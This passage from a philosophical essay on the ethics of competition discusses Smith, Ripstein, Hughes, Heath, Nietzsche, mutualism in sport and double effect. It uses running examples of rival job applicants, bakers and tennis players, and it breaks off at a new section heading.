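Smith's defence, on Jütten's reading, therefore rests on what people owe each other, while Mill's rests on general benefit. If experience showed that everyone did better when established millers were protected from newcomers, Mill would have to consider giving them a right to that protection, but Smith could still say that the newcomer had injured nobody. Mill also observed that conflicts of interest between individuals "often arise from bad social institutions", but that some would arise under any institutions.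 So he could have accepted Hussain's complaint about the institutions without accepting that Karim had a complaint against Ruth.

### Using one's own means

Followers of Immanuel Kant have developed the defence from rights furthest. In *Force and Freedom* (2009), Arthur Ripstein describes freedom as independence. People are independent when nobody else decides what purposes their bodies and belongings will serve. Suppose Sam opens a shop next to John's and sells similar goods for less. John may lose most of his income, but he still has his premises, stock and skills, and can still decide what to do with them. Sam has used only his own means to make a better offer, and the customers have used only their own money to accept it. Setting fire to John's shop would have destroyed John's means, and borrowing his van without asking would have put it to a purpose he had not chosen.

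In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Ripstein argues that respecting each person's sovereignty over himself requires giving up Mill's focus on harm. A stranger who slips into an empty house, naps in the owner's bed and leaves no trace wrongs the owner without harming anyone. Sam, by contrast, has harmed John without wronging him.

A critic may reply that a shop without customers is not much use, so Sam has reduced what John can do with his means. Ripstein would accept this but deny that it reduces John's freedom, because John was never entitled to surroundings that suited his plans. If he were, he could veto any choice by his neighbours that made his plans harder to carry out.

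This answer depends on what people are entitled to, and the law can change that. Some cities sell taxi medallions, which give their holders the right to offer rides without competition from unlicensed drivers. A driver who offers rides without a medallion infringes the holders' rights, even if he uses only his own car and petrol. Similarly, if Rav Huna's ruling were law, the second miller would be infringing the first miller's rights. The Kantian argument shows that people who stay within a given set of rights don't wrong each other by competing, but it would take further argument to show that the law shouldn't give a miller or an accountant more protection.

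Robert Hughes argues in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* (2019) that competition can pass Kant's Formula of Universal Law, under which people should act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Competition seems to fail this test, because Ruth can hardly want everyone to get the job, but Hughes replies that this objection leaves out part of the competitor's principle. Someone who means to take the first place in a queue "no matter what" would have to approve of other people shoving her aside, whereas someone who means to take it if nobody else has got there first can accept others doing the same.

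In *Kantian Ethics in Competitive Contexts*, Hughes does put a condition on competitors' motives. He says they must accept ethical limits and value more than just winning. They must also value the activity itself or its wider role, such as its contribution to efficient production. Ruth, who wants interesting work, probably satisfies this condition. Karim would not if he applied only to beat an old classmate.

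### When a rival breaks the rules

Fair competitors often face unfair ones. Hughes imagines several firms that make and sell identical widgets at the same price. All pay a tax that costs more than their profit margin. One large firm starts evading the tax and cuts its price by more than that margin. The others can try to sue, lobby for better enforcement, shame the evader or cut their costs. If none of this works, they must evade the tax too or eventually close.

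Hughes thinks the honest firms are plainly victims of unfairness, and that this is a problem for common accounts of why people should obey the law. One such account is that lawbreakers free-ride on everyone else's efforts, but an honest widget-maker has to choose between imposing an unfair burden and bearing one, and it isn't obvious that he must bear it. Other philosophers defend only a pro tanto duty to obey, which the unfairness might outweigh.

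Hughes's own answer depends on the kind of law. Some laws, such as tax law, rules on overtime pay and limits on air pollution, settle who may use money, land or other physical resources without serious interference. He argues that a firm must obey these laws even if doing so puts it out of business. Every firm demands that other people respect its property, and most of that property exists only because of law. If a firm may evade tax to avoid being a victim of unfairness, members of the public who suffer from its evasion may shoplift from it for the same reason, which it can't consistently accept. An employer who stops paying overtime because a competitor has stopped is likewise taking money that belongs to the workers.

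Parking rules are different. Suppose a removal company saves money by ignoring one-hour parking limits so that it can fit several long-distance deliveries into a tight schedule. Hughes thinks its rivals may do the same if they would otherwise lose their business or much of their market, though it would have been wrong for any of them to break the limits first. They need somewhere to park, but they don't need the fairest and most efficient parking system possible, so they can give up that benefit without contradicting themselves. He is cautious about this conclusion, saying that at least none of the arguments he has considered explains why they must obey.

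He also allows exceptions to the stricter rule. Domestic workers who would starve if they declared their wages need not declare them. People also need not follow a law that custom has replaced. For example, Italian tax officials in the 1970s reportedly expected firms to understate their profits by 30 to 70 percent. They answered each return with a bill several times as large, and the two sides bargained from there. If a rancher grazes his cattle on a neighbour's land, the neighbour may perhaps graze her cattle on his land, but their competitors may not use anyone else's land to keep up.

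The ranchers illustrate the principle better than the vans do. A competitor's misconduct may justify a response against him, but it seldom justifies harming people who did nothing wrong. The shoppers who can't find a parking space also did nothing wrong, so Hughes has to say that their loss is too slight to matter in the way unpaid wages do. That is plausible when there is only one van, but less plausible when vans fill the street.

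### What a role can permit

The competitors discussed so far have mostly done things that would be innocent anywhere, such as applying for a job or lowering a price. But a barrister is allowed to try to make a truthful witness look unreliable, and people would object if she did the same to a friend outside court. Adversarial ethics is the study of what people may do to one another within competitive roles such as advocate, athlete or firm.

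In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum asked whether a role can make such acts permissible. One of his examples is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the king, then the Revolution, and beheaded the king. Sanson could say that he had only done what executioners do. Applbaum thought this was not enough, because giving an act a professional name does not change what it does to the person on the scaffold. According to Joseph Heath's *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), Applbaum concluded that adversarial institutions usually lead people to do things that are pro tanto wrong, but that the good these institutions do may make the acts permissible overall.

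Heath largely agrees, and explains why competition needs this kind of defence. If the runners in a race train for three hours a day, a less talented runner can gain by training for four. The others then have to match him, and the most talented runner still wins, so they have all given up an extra hour for nothing. From the runners' point of view, Heath says, training is like dropping litter on a train, since each gains by doing it and all lose when everyone does. Sellers who undercut each other are in the same position. Society encourages both kinds of competition because other people benefit. Spectators see better races, buyers pay less, and prices show which goods are scarce.

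He therefore calls a competition healthy when its benefits to others outweigh the competitors' losses. Training passes this test, but steroid use fails because it ruins athletes' health. Whether a competition is healthy depends mainly on its rules, because athletes and firms want to win and can't be relied on to aim at the public good. A footballer about to kick the winning goal need not ask how he would feel if the other side scored it against him.

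The permission comes with conditions, which Heath takes from good sportsmanship. Competitors must keep their hostility inside the contest, obey the rules even when nobody is looking, and not exploit loopholes. Wayne Norman, in an essay for the Kenan Institute for Ethics, gives the example of an athlete who stays on his feet and tries to score when he could fake a fall and win a penalty. Norman thinks such competitors keep in mind the people outside the game whose interests it should serve.

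Heath adds that firms must not profit from market failures, for example by polluting a river or exploiting customers' ignorance, and must not lobby against laws that would correct these failures. In 1994, Hungarian paprika makers improved the colour of their spice with ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead. Once some had done it, others followed to keep their customers. Heath also condemns legal tricks, such as advertising a food as "now fat free" when it never contained fat.

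A bakery that takes customers from its neighbour, like a factory that pollutes, causes a loss it doesn't compensate, so it may be unclear why only the pollution is forbidden. Economists usually answer that the neighbour's lost sales are matched by gains to buyers, who get cheaper or better bread, while pollution destroys something without giving anyone a matching benefit. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it concerns efficiency and might not satisfy the ruined baker.

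Heath is stricter than Hughes about copying a rival. He thinks a firm should always refuse to play dirty, although the pressure on it may provide an excuse. An excused act is still wrong, unlike a justified one, but the person may deserve less blame for it. Hughes would consider the removal company justified in parking illegally because its rival does, while Heath would consider it at best excused.

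### Whether competing needs a justification

If permission to compete depends on public benefit, the critics of competition seem to be partly right. If Ruth may compete only because society gains, there must be something objectionable about competing that the gain outweighs. Applbaum accepts this for most adversarial conduct. Heath admits that his own position is "somewhat tricky", since it involves using competitors as instruments for other people's benefit. Dominic Martin's thesis, *Rivalité et marchés* (2012), sets a stricter condition. He holds that people may pursue their preferences at each other's expense only if this produces social benefits that nothing else, including a co-operative scheme, could produce, and does not cause too much harm.

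This seems too demanding for many contests. Two friends who play chess in a locked room benefit nobody else, and few people would ask them for a justification. Heath's comparison with litter is also incomplete, because passengers can reasonably expect each other to keep the carriage clean, but Karim can't reasonably expect Ruth not to prepare for her interview.

It seems better to ask whether an act would be open to complaint outside the contest. Opening a shop or applying for a job would not be, so Smith's defence is enough to justify these acts without any public benefit. But a witness who is honest could complain about being attacked, so the barrister must be justified by the benefit that courts get from hearing both sides. Acts that need this kind of justification are likely to be more common in friction competition, where people succeed by affecting each other's performance.

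Defenders of the market sometimes want to use both arguments. In *Libertarianism, Utility and Economic Competition*, Jonathan Wolff argues that one can defend economic competition by its consequences, but that libertarians who reject moral arguments from consequences can't use this defence, and so have no foundation for the economy they favour. They might answer with the argument about Sam and John, but that argument shows only why Sam may open his shop, not why a society should arrange most of its work through such contests.

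### Consent to the contest

Boxers have a simpler defence, which is that they consent. A punch in the street is an assault, but each boxer has agreed to be punched in the ring, so neither can complain of a fair punch. This defence is convincing because both know what they are agreeing to, either could have refused without losing much, and either can stop. Their consent covers only what the rules allow, so a boxer can still complain if his opponent bites him.

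Most competitors have not agreed to anything so clearly. Applbaum, as Heath reports, warned against treating expectation as consent. Someone buying a used car may expect the dealer to lie about its defects, but that doesn't entitle the dealer to lie. The inference from expectation to consent is weakest when people have no good alternative to taking part. Some have no choice at all. The first miller didn't agree to compete with anyone, but was in a competition once his neighbour built a second mill. He hadn't waived any claim to the customers, so if the newcomer did him no wrong, it must be because he had no such claim.

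By applying, Karim accepted that the panel would compare him with other people, so he can't reasonably complain that it did. But he needed a salary, and every other employer would have made him compete too. In *On Liberty*, Mill treats a person's voluntary choice as evidence that what he chooses is desirable, or at least endurable, to him. Karim's application is evidence only that he preferred an interview to having no chance of the job. He may still have preferred a lottery, which nobody offered him, and he may not accept a society in which his health cover depends on the result.

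Consent fails as a defence, but that doesn't mean Ruth wronged him. She didn't force him to apply, and she had no more choice than he did.

### The people who make others compete

Christoph Lütge, the German business ethicist from whom Drissen and Engelen took their point about rules, defends competitive society as a whole in *The Ethics of Competition: How a Competitive Society Is Good for All* (2019). He thinks much of the moral suspicion of competition survives from societies with little economic growth, where one family could become richer only if another became poorer. In a growing economy, he argues, competition under suitable rules brings new products and lower prices, and it threatens people who would otherwise keep their privileges. He wants more competition in fields such as education and health care.

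Lütge also thinks that moralists should direct their demands at the rules more than at individuals. A firm that behaves better than the law requires may lose its business to one that doesn't, as the honest widget-makers did. If the rules make decent conduct profitable, no firm has to choose between behaving well and staying in business. Heath's position is similar, but Lütge is more hopeful about how much good rules can achieve.

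A related argument is that ending one contest may only start another. *The Morality of the Market Process and the Normative Implications of Catallactic Competition* contrasts competition between people who trade and pay for what they want with competition for legal status and political privilege. Competition for status and privilege tends to make people's prospects depend on their creed, sex, race or rank, while market competition tends to reduce that dependence. If Ruth and Karim didn't compete by interview, they might have to compete for the hospital director's favour. That is a good reason to prefer an interview to patronage, but not to a lottery or a guaranteed income.

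Lütge argues from results, so he needs evidence that everyone gains, including people who lose repeatedly. Such evidence would show that a competitive society is worth having, but a critic could still ask whether those who set it up had wronged anyone. In Hussain's example of the emperor's arena, neither citizen wrongs the other by running for the only exit, but their innocence does not excuse the emperor.

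Lütge could reply that the emperor gives his captives nothing, whereas a competitive society gives its members a higher standard of living and can support those who lose. That is a substantial difference, and with enough support for losers, Lütge's society would be much like one Hussain would accept. But this reply defends the organisers by the benefits they provide, and doesn't rely on the innocence of the people they set against each other.

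The organisers of a labour market are harder to identify. No single person designed the one in which Ruth and Karim applied for the same job. Voters elected the legislators who made its laws on employment, taxes and health care over many decades. If the arrangement wrongs Karim, some responsibility may lie with the citizens who keep it in place, including Ruth and Karim themselves.

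## The view that a contest can be good for everyone in it

Even if Ruth did Karim no wrong by competing with him, he might have been better off without the competition. Some defenders of contests make the bolder claim that certain goods exist only because people oppose each other, and that the loser shares in them. If they are right, someone who objects to rivalry as such objects to something that rivals can do for each other.

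### Good strife

Near the start of *Works and Days*, written in about 700 BC, the Greek poet Hesiod says there are two kinds of Strife on earth. One causes war, and people honour her only because they must. The other gets a lazy man to work when he sees his rich neighbour ploughing, planting and putting his house in order. Hesiod calls this second Strife good for people, and adds that potters are angry with potters and beggars envy beggars. He is advising his brother Perses, who he says took more than his share of their inheritance with the help of bribed judges. Perses now hangs around the courts looking for more quarrels, and Hesiod wants him to go home and farm.

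Hesiod's advice contrasts growing more grain with taking a brother's. But a farmer who copies his neighbour's hard work takes nothing from him, so the two are hardly competing. Two potters do compete if the village needs only so many pots, and two beggars probably do too. Hesiod also praises good Strife for filling the barn, which a man could do without a rival, so in his account rivalry spurs people on to a good that doesn't depend on it.

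Friedrich Nietzsche drew a stronger claim from these lines in "Homer's Contest", an essay of 1872 that appeared in English in *Early Greek Philosophy & Other Essays* (1911). Scholars of his time suspected that the lines about angry potters and envious beggars were not genuine, because such feelings seemed to belong with the bad Strife. Nietzsche replied that they were reading their own morality into the poem. He thought the Greeks regarded envy as the gift of a kindly goddess, as long as it led people to compete rather than kill. He was therefore defending the grudge as well as the wish to have what a better person has, which was all that Aquinas excused.

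Nietzsche believed that the contest and Greek cruelty had a common source. Alexander the Great dragged the defender of Gaza alive behind his chariot, and victorious cities executed the men they captured and sold the women and children. He thought the contest turned the same impulse to better use. Wilson (2005), in *Nietzsche's Early Political Thinking*, describes this as strife channelling itself into the forms of culture and the state. Nietzsche imagines Plato boasting that he could write better myths than the sophist Protagoras and livelier scenes than the dramatists, and admitting that only the contest had made him a poet.

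A contest of this kind needs several able people. When the citizens of Ephesus banished Hermodorus, they reportedly declared, "Among us nobody shall be the best". Nietzsche thought this declaration expressed the original purpose of ostracism, the Greek practice of exiling a prominent citizen. On his account, the city removed someone who had outgrown his rivals so that the others would start competing again. He wrote that the Greeks wanted "a second genius" as protection against the first.

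Nietzsche's example of what happens to someone without a rival is Miltiades, the Athenian general who defeated the Persians at Marathon. After that victory, Miltiades had no equal in Athens. He misused public money and his reputation to pursue an old grudge against a man from Paros, broke into a temple there at night, injured himself climbing back over the wall, and died in disgrace. Nietzsche thought Athens and Sparta also ruined themselves once each had overpowered its rivals.

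Nietzsche's history is doubtful. Athens killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children during its long war with Sparta, a very able rival. His more modest point, that people behave worse when nobody can check them, is easier to believe, but it is a better argument for dividing power than for contests.

Nietzsche also did not claim that a contest is good for everyone in it. Hermodorus was banished for being too good. In Nietzsche's account, Greek boys competed for the glory of their city, and this aim also kept their ambition within bounds, so Athens benefited even when a particular boy lost. Many people in Athens could not compete at all. In "The Greek State", an essay in the same volume, Nietzsche says that culture depends on slavery, because many people have to labour so that a few can make art. A defence of competition that needs only great achievements can ignore whether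 the losers benefit, or the people who never had a chance to compete.

### The opponent as a partner

Mutualism is the view that a good contest is a cooperative pursuit of excellence that benefits all its contestants, including the loser. Its best-known defender in the philosophy of sport is Robert Simon, whose book on the subject first came out in 1985 as *Sports and Social Values*, according to Hamilton College's *Simon Publishes Fourth Edition of Fair Play* (2014). He presents athletic competition as a "mutually acceptable quest for excellence", in the words of Hamilton College's *Fair Play*, an earlier notice of the book. Each player needs the other's best effort to find out how well he can play and to become better, so a rival helps him by opposing him as hard as the rules allow.

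Suppose Ruth and Karim play tennis. Karim has a weak backhand, so Ruth serves to it, and he loses most of those points in the first set. In the second, he starts to stand further over and hit the ball earlier, so she has to vary her serve. They reach the third set level, and Ruth wins it 7–5. Every serve to Karim's backhand made him less likely to win, but it also gave him a problem that he spent the afternoon solving. If Ruth had served to his forehand out of kindness, he would have had a better chance of winning, but the match would have been less worth playing. A practice wall would have been no substitute for Ruth, because it can't aim at his weak side.

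Ruth and Karim share the long rallies, the suspense and the improvement in their play, but not the points or the victory. When Ruth hits a serve Karim can't reach, he has every reason to hope it lands out, however much he admires her serving.

To see how the two kinds of good combine, suppose that a close match is worth 3 to each player, a one-sided match is worth 1, and winning either adds 2. The loser of a close match then gets 3, as much as the winner of a one-sided match. With even chances, a close match is worth 4 on average (3, plus half of 2), so even a player sure of beating a beginner would do better to find an equal. But if winning added 6, beating the beginner would be worth 7 and the close match only 6 on average, so each player would prefer a weak opponent. The preference switches when winning is worth more than 4, which is twice the difference between a close match and a one-sided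 one. Mutualism therefore seems to depend on how much the players care about the game compared with the result.

Several philosophers of sport have held that this cooperation is all in the players' attitudes. Nguyen, in *Competition as Cooperation*, agrees that games turn competition into cooperation but thinks that attitudes can't explain most of it. In tennis, for example, a player who wants only to crush her opponent may give him the best match of his life, while two generous players may have a dull afternoon if one is far better than the other. A good match depends on well-designed rules and a suitable opponent, and good intentions can't replace them.

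Pruss (2016), in *Competitive sports*, describes two opposing teams as parts of one larger group, whose members cooperate by competing. He compares them to lawyers who serve truth and justice by each presenting one side of a case as well as possible. But a contest can have a good purpose without being good for each person in it. A trial may serve justice very well, but a client who loses his house has not shared in the benefit as Karim shared in the tennis.

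### Playing to win

Other philosophers think that mutualists have misdescribed sport. In *Competition, cooperation, and an adversarial model of sport* (2018), Sinclair MacRae builds on the adversarial ethics of Applbaum and Heath to argue that mutualism is not the most defensible ideal for athletes. MacRae (2023) adds that cooperative norms guide people towards an outcome in which everyone wins, while competitive norms exist to maintain one in which somebody wins and somebody loses. He thinks well-designed norms also promote the benefits that other people get from the pursuit of winning, so he doesn't reduce sport to winning alone.

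If Ruth and Karim were building a garden wall together and she noticed that he was slow on his left side, she would take over some of the work there. When they play tennis, she hits the ball to that side. A mutualist can call this help too, but helping people ordinarily means making them more likely to succeed at what they are trying to do, and Karim is trying to win. It would be more accurate to say that Ruth serves one of his aims by hindering him in another.

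Professional players may not have the second aim in mind. Human Kinetics' *Competition and fair play* reports the philosopher Steffen Borge's view that elite players understand themselves to be playing mainly to win. They tacitly agree to try their best to beat each other, and they leave the referee to decide whether anyone has broken the rules. Players in a casual game without a referee have to settle such questions themselves, and if they fall out over the score, they may have nobody to play with next week. Mutualism therefore describes casual games better than professional ones.

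*The compatibility of zero-sum logic and mutualism in sport* (2018) defends the mutualists by arguing that athletes can wholeheartedly pursue both a clear victory and shared excellence at the same time. This seems right about most of a match, because playing as well as possible serves both aims. But the aims conflict when Karim's racket breaks in the third set and Ruth, his opponent, has a spare. If she lends it to him, she gets a real match but may lose. If she doesn't, she wins without breaking any rule. Many people would think less of her for that, and mutualism explains why. A philosopher who holds the adversarial view could praise the loan as generous and still say that she didn't owe it to him.

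William Morgan gives the wish to win a larger place than mutualists usually do. His article "What Fictionalists Get Wrong About the Value of Winning", in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* (2026), is a reply to philosophers who think that sports fans only make believe that winning matters. These philosophers ask how it could matter whether someone puts an orange ball through a hoop. Morgan uses a distinction from Bernard Suits, a philosopher of games, between putting a ball through a hoop, which anyone with a ladder can do, and winning at basketball. To win, a team has to do it more often than the other side by the inefficient means that the rules allow. This takes complex skills and intense effort, and the chance of failure is high, so Morgan thinks that winning is an achievement. He thinks it has value in itself because it involves the excellent use of basic human capacities.

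Players who lose a good match have also achieved something, he says, but less. Those who push their opponents to excel but never beat any of them may have achieved very little. He also holds that players must really be trying to win. A footballer may disguise which way he is about to run, because deceiving opponents is one of the skills of the game, but fans detest a player who pretends to be hurt. Morgan's example is an Italian who collapsed as if with a career-ending injury, then got up seconds later to celebrate his team's goal.

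At least where the game is difficult, this gives an answer to Knight, who could find no ethical ground for approving of competition as a motive. It is harder to see why the winner's achievement should be so much greater than the loser's. Suppose Ruth wins the last point because the ball clips the net and drops over. She and Karim have still used much the same skills, with the same effort, all afternoon. Morgan could reply that achieving something includes reaching the goal, and that a climber who turns back just below the summit hasn't climbed the mountain. But two climbers can both reach a summit, while only one player can win a match, so if Morgan is right, the players can't share one of the best things in a contest.

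Part of his account does support the mutualists. Beating a beginner isn't difficult, so it isn't much of an achievement. Players therefore have a reason to hope for a strong opponent who plays well, but only if they want the achievement and not just the trophy.

### When competition spoils the activity

People who love an activity may still have to compete for money, jobs and reputation to keep doing it. Yvette Drissen argues in *Competition and its tendency to corrupt philosophy* that such competition can damage the activity itself, even when it is fair. She uses the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's terms. A practice is a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as farming or chess. Its internal goods, such as the particular strategic imagination that chess players develop, can be gained only by taking part in that kind of activity. Its external goods, such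 as money and status, are not necessarily connected to it. In MacIntyre's example, the external good is the sweets a child gets for winning at chess.

In MacIntyre's view, internal goods benefit everyone in the practice, while people typically compete for external goods, so some must lose. Winning at chess fits neither description. It makes no sense apart from chess, which suggests that it is an internal good, but only one player can have it. MacIntyre's distinction therefore can't prove that both sides can have everything valuable in a contest, and Morgan's view of winning would count against that claim.

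Philosophy is a better case for Drissen, because she thinks competition isn't part of what philosophy is. Chess without competitive rules would no longer be chess, but people can paint portraits or argue about free will without trying to beat anyone. Although philosophers talk of attacking positions and winning arguments, a good philosopher, she says, is happy to be mistaken if someone else's idea leads to better understanding, and everyone can learn from an excellent paper.

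The trouble comes when philosophers compete for what they need to keep working. Candidates for a post all publish more just to keep level with each other, like Heath's runners, who all train longer without changing who wins. Someone who could improve a colleague's paper at a conference may keep quiet because they both want the same grants. Researchers on short contracts spend so much time applying for the next one that they have little left for the research that might get them a permanent post. Drissen calls a practice corrupt when competition for external goods seriously hinders people from achieving its internal goods, and she treats corruption as a matter of degree. She accepts that philosophy needs money and that some competition for it is useful. Peer review, for instance, improves papers as well as ranking their authors.

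She suggests three signs that competition has gone too far: combative language, stress and burnout, and a lack of variety in the people who do philosophy and the ways they do it. None is conclusive, and she admits that each may have other causes. Combative language seems the weakest sign, since chess players talk of attack and defence without harming chess. Her argument also leaves out what rivalry may contribute. If Nietzsche was even partly right about Plato, Plato's wish to outdo the sophists and dramatists produced some of the best philosophy. The rabbis made a similar point when they said that jealousy among teachers increases wisdom.

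Drissen's argument applies to other practices too, but to some more than others. Auditors, who check whether a company's accounts are true, are often paid by the companies they check. If they compete for clients, a strict auditor may lose work to a lenient one, and the accounts become less reliable. In a sprint, by contrast, the prize goes to the fastest runner, and running fast is what sprinters are trying to do. Competition seems most likely to corrupt a practice when the people who give the rewards can't easily see the quality that matters and have to judge by something else, such as publications or satisfied clients. It can also corrupt practices that are competitive by nature, as when two chess players agree in advance to draw because a draw suits both of them in the tournament.

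McMurtry similarly blamed external rewards for the ills of professional hockey, but he thought the damage followed almost inevitably. Drissen's claim is more cautious and easier to defend. It is also an objection to the results of competition, though these harm the practice as well as the competitors. If a university could award its posts by competition without making anyone's philosophy worse, she would not object on these grounds.

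### When the prize is a livelihood

The mutualist defence works well for the tennis match. Ruth and Karim are evenly matched, they enjoy the game, and trying to win makes them play it better. Karim also loses very little. He can practise his backhand and play again next Saturday, so he can still use what he gained from the match.

Almost none of this applies to their competition for the accountant's job. They didn't meet, and neither brought out anything better in the other. Karim may have prepared more carefully because he expected strong applicants, but he was preparing to impress a panel, and few people think that skill is worth developing for its own sake. In terms of the invented numbers, the interview itself is worth almost nothing to either of them and the salary is worth a great deal, so both would be glad to face the weakest opponents they could find.

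Raising the stakes can have the same effect on a game people would otherwise enjoy. Zidaru and Hopkinson open their introduction to a volume on competition with *Squid Game*, the South Korean television series in which people in debt play children's games for a fortune and the losers die. The players team up to get past an obstacle and then turn on each other, even on friends and spouses. Children play games like these for fun, but when the losers die, the contest can't plausibly be called a mutual quest for excellence.

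Losing a job is much less terrible than that, but it can also take away the shared goods. Two philosophers competing for the only post in their field may have improved each other's work for years. The one who fails to get it may have to take a job that leaves no time for philosophy, and then she loses the conversation and criticism she valued as well as the salary. A mutualist can say that their rivalry was good for both of them until the appointment. To justify filling the post by competition, he would have to appeal to something else, such as what the students gain from having the better teacher, or how well the university treats the candidate it rejects.

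## Whether competing requires willing or disregarding another's loss

When two philosophers compete for the only post in their field, each knows that getting it may end the other's career. Critics and defenders of competition disagree about what competitors must want or feel about such a loss. If competing required wishing a rival harm, Aquinas's complaints about the envious and Rousseau's about the rich would apply to everyone who competes for a job. But if competitors need only accept that someone else will lose, critics have to explain why accepting this is wrong.

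Suppose Ruth learns before her interview that Karim is the other candidate. She foresees his loss if she expects that he won't get the job if she does. She intends it if it is her aim or part of her plan, for example if she spreads a rumour to turn the panel against him. She hopes for it if she would be glad to hear that he had answered badly, even if she would do nothing to bring that about. She disregards it if she gives it no weight in deciding how hard to try.

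Ruth can hardly avoid foreseeing that Karim will lose if she wins, but she may foresee it with regret. She can also hope for his loss without intending it, like a candidate who hopes that her rival's train is late but would never delay it. Disregarding another's loss requires neither hoping for it nor intending it, and an applicant who never thinks about the other applicants may show more disregard than one who wishes them bad luck.

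### Double effect, price cuts and duels

Philosophers who think it matters whether a person intends a harm or only foresees it often appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. On this doctrine, people may sometimes cause a harm they would not be allowed to aim at. In its usual form, the doctrine permits this only if the act is permissible apart from the harm, the person does not want the harm for its own sake, the harm is not the means to the good she is after, and that good is important enough to justify the harm. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some people next door will die, may meet these conditions. A pilot who bombs their homes to frighten the enemy into surrender does not, even if he kills no more people, because he uses their deaths as a means to bring about the surrender.

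A rough test is whether the plan would have failed without the harm. The first pilot would be relieved to learn that the neighbours were away, but the second would have to try again.

A price cut can meet the conditions of double effect if the seller foresees a rival's loss but does not intend it. Suppose a baker spends £2 on each loaf and sells 200 a day at £3, making £200. He cuts the price to £2.70, sells 320 and makes £224. He foresees that most of the new customers will come from the baker across the street, but her loss is not his means, because he would make the same £224 if they had all just moved to the town. Now suppose he charges £1.80 instead. Even if he sells 400 loaves, he loses £80 a day, and the plan makes sense only if she closes and he can then raise his price. He therefore intends her ruin, and the cut fails the conditions even if customers prefer the lower price while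 it lasts.

Even the first price cut has to meet the last condition, that the good is important enough. The baker would earn an extra £24 a day and his customers would get cheaper bread, but his neighbour might lose her shop. Smith's runner doesn't have to weigh gains against losses in this way, since he may run as fast as he can provided he trips nobody. Few people who accept double effect in war would require a baker to make this calculation. They could say that his neighbour had no claim to her customers, so losing them is not the kind of harm the doctrine covers.

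A duel more clearly requires people to will an opponent's loss. Hussain calls a contest "specifically adversarial" if people can win it only by harming an opponent on purpose, and he gives the duel as an example. A man whose pistol goes off by accident and hits his opponent has not won the duel, whereas a tennis player whose mishit drops over the net still gets the point. Many real duels ended at the first wound, but a duellist still had to aim at wounding his opponent, and one who deliberately fired into the air was no longer trying to win.

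### Whether aiming to win includes aiming at the other's defeat

Hussain is right that the rules of tennis require a player only to intend to return every ball, since a player who always does so will eventually win. But hardly anyone wins a serious match that way. Once both players can keep the ball in play, each has to try to make the other fail. Ruth served to Karim's backhand because she expected him to miss. If he had returned those serves well, her plan would have failed, so by the test of the two pilots she intended him to miss. The same is true of a drop shot or a feint in football.

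This is not much of a problem for Hussain, who claims that competitive institutions do not usually require people to intend to harm or defeat each other. A missed backhand is also hardly a harm. A boxer who tries for a knockout, however, means to hurt his opponent and uses the injury to win. The doctrine of double effect cannot excuse him, so a defender of boxing has to rely on the opponent's consent.

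In what Agmon calls parallel competition, nobody has to cause a rival's mistakes. A sprinter works only on her own running, and Ruth, in her interview, works only on her own answers. Yet a sprinter who aims to win aims to finish ahead of the others, which she cannot do unless they finish behind her. The factory bombing is different, because the people who live beside the factory might have been away when the bomb fell.

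The philosopher Philippa Foot raised a similar difficulty for double effect in 1967. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the water is rising around the people trapped behind him. If they blow him up with dynamite, they can't plausibly say that they intended to break him into pieces but merely foresaw that he would die, because the two are too close. A rival's defeat is at least as close to one's own victory as the man's death is to his being blown to pieces.

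Someone who wants to win as such seems to want the others to finish behind, which Fredericks calls an exclusionary desire. One might object that people don't intend everything their success involves. A man who intends to marry Anna knows that her other suitor will then not marry her, but he need not be aiming at that. However, he can say everything he wants without mentioning the other suitor, while a sprinter cannot say she wants to come first without at least implicitly mentioning other runners.

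Many competitors don't want to win for its own sake. Ruth would still get everything she wanted if the hospital hired both candidates, and a sprinter who runs for the prize money would be just as happy if the organisers paid everyone the same. Only a sprinter who wanted to be the fastest would be disappointed.

Even she aims at very little of what the others lose. She wants to finish ahead of the runner-up, but his misery about it is not part of her aim, and she would still have won if he had walked off laughing. If he needed the prize to pay his rent, his unpaid rent is not part of her aim either. Double effect can therefore separate her aim from most of the harm. It can't do so when people mind the lower place itself, as the villagers who danced around Rousseau's tree did. A singer who wants her neighbours to admire her more than anyone else wants them to admire the others less, and that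 is what hurts the others.

### Hoping and disregarding

Hussain accepts that the tenure contest he calls S2, in which only one of two physicists, A and B, can keep her post, gives each a reason to hope that the other fails. He bases his objection on disregard because hoping usually makes no difference to the result. A's wishes don't affect how well B's experiments go. But if A holds back to spare B, she can lose her own post, so the scheme rewards her for disregarding B's loss.

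Suppose that A and B each have a 50% chance of tenure. One more paper by either would raise the writer's chance by 4 percentage points and lower the other's by 4, and each thinks the work worth doing only for a gain of at least 3.5 points. If A ignores B's loss, she writes the paper. If she counts each point B loses as a quarter of a point lost to herself, her net gain is only 3 points, and she doesn't write it. If B is equally considerate, neither writes the extra paper, their chances stay at 50%, and both save the work. But if B ignores A's loss and writes one, B's chance rises to 54% and A's falls to 46%. Under S1, where A's paper doesn't lower B's chance, A would write it however much she cared about B.

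The considerate physicists do better than two ruthless ones would, since they have the same chances for less effort. Two friends who trusted each other could compete this way for years. But each could gain by secretly working harder, and neither can easily check whether the other is doing so. Disregarding a rival's loss is therefore less a requirement of competing than a way to protect oneself against a rival who may already be doing the same.

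Hussain also says that A has a reason not to be moved by the setbacks she causes B. This follows less directly. A might write every paper she can, feel sorry about what each one does to B, and spend her evenings helping B look for another post. She gives B's loss no weight in deciding how hard to work, but it would be odd to say she disregards B. Hussain could answer that sorrow is little comfort if it never changes what anyone does, and that it may slow A down. That answer seems too harsh, since help in finding another post would be worth a good deal to B.

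In a game, giving weight to the other person's loss can be disrespectful. Karim would probably be insulted to learn that Ruth had served gently because he hates losing. He might feel differently if she withdrew from the job interview because he needed the salary more. His pride might suffer, but he would be able to pay his rent.

Hussain's reason for concentrating on disregard concerns what the rules encourage people to do, and it doesn't show that disregard is the worse attitude. Most people would think less of A if she hoped that B's laboratory would flood than if she just got on with her own work. Someone judging A's character should therefore worry more about what she hopes, although what the department rewards matters more in judging the department. Such hopes can also affect the result when people can act on them unnoticed, for example by leaving a rival's name off an invitation.

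### A problem for strict consequentialists

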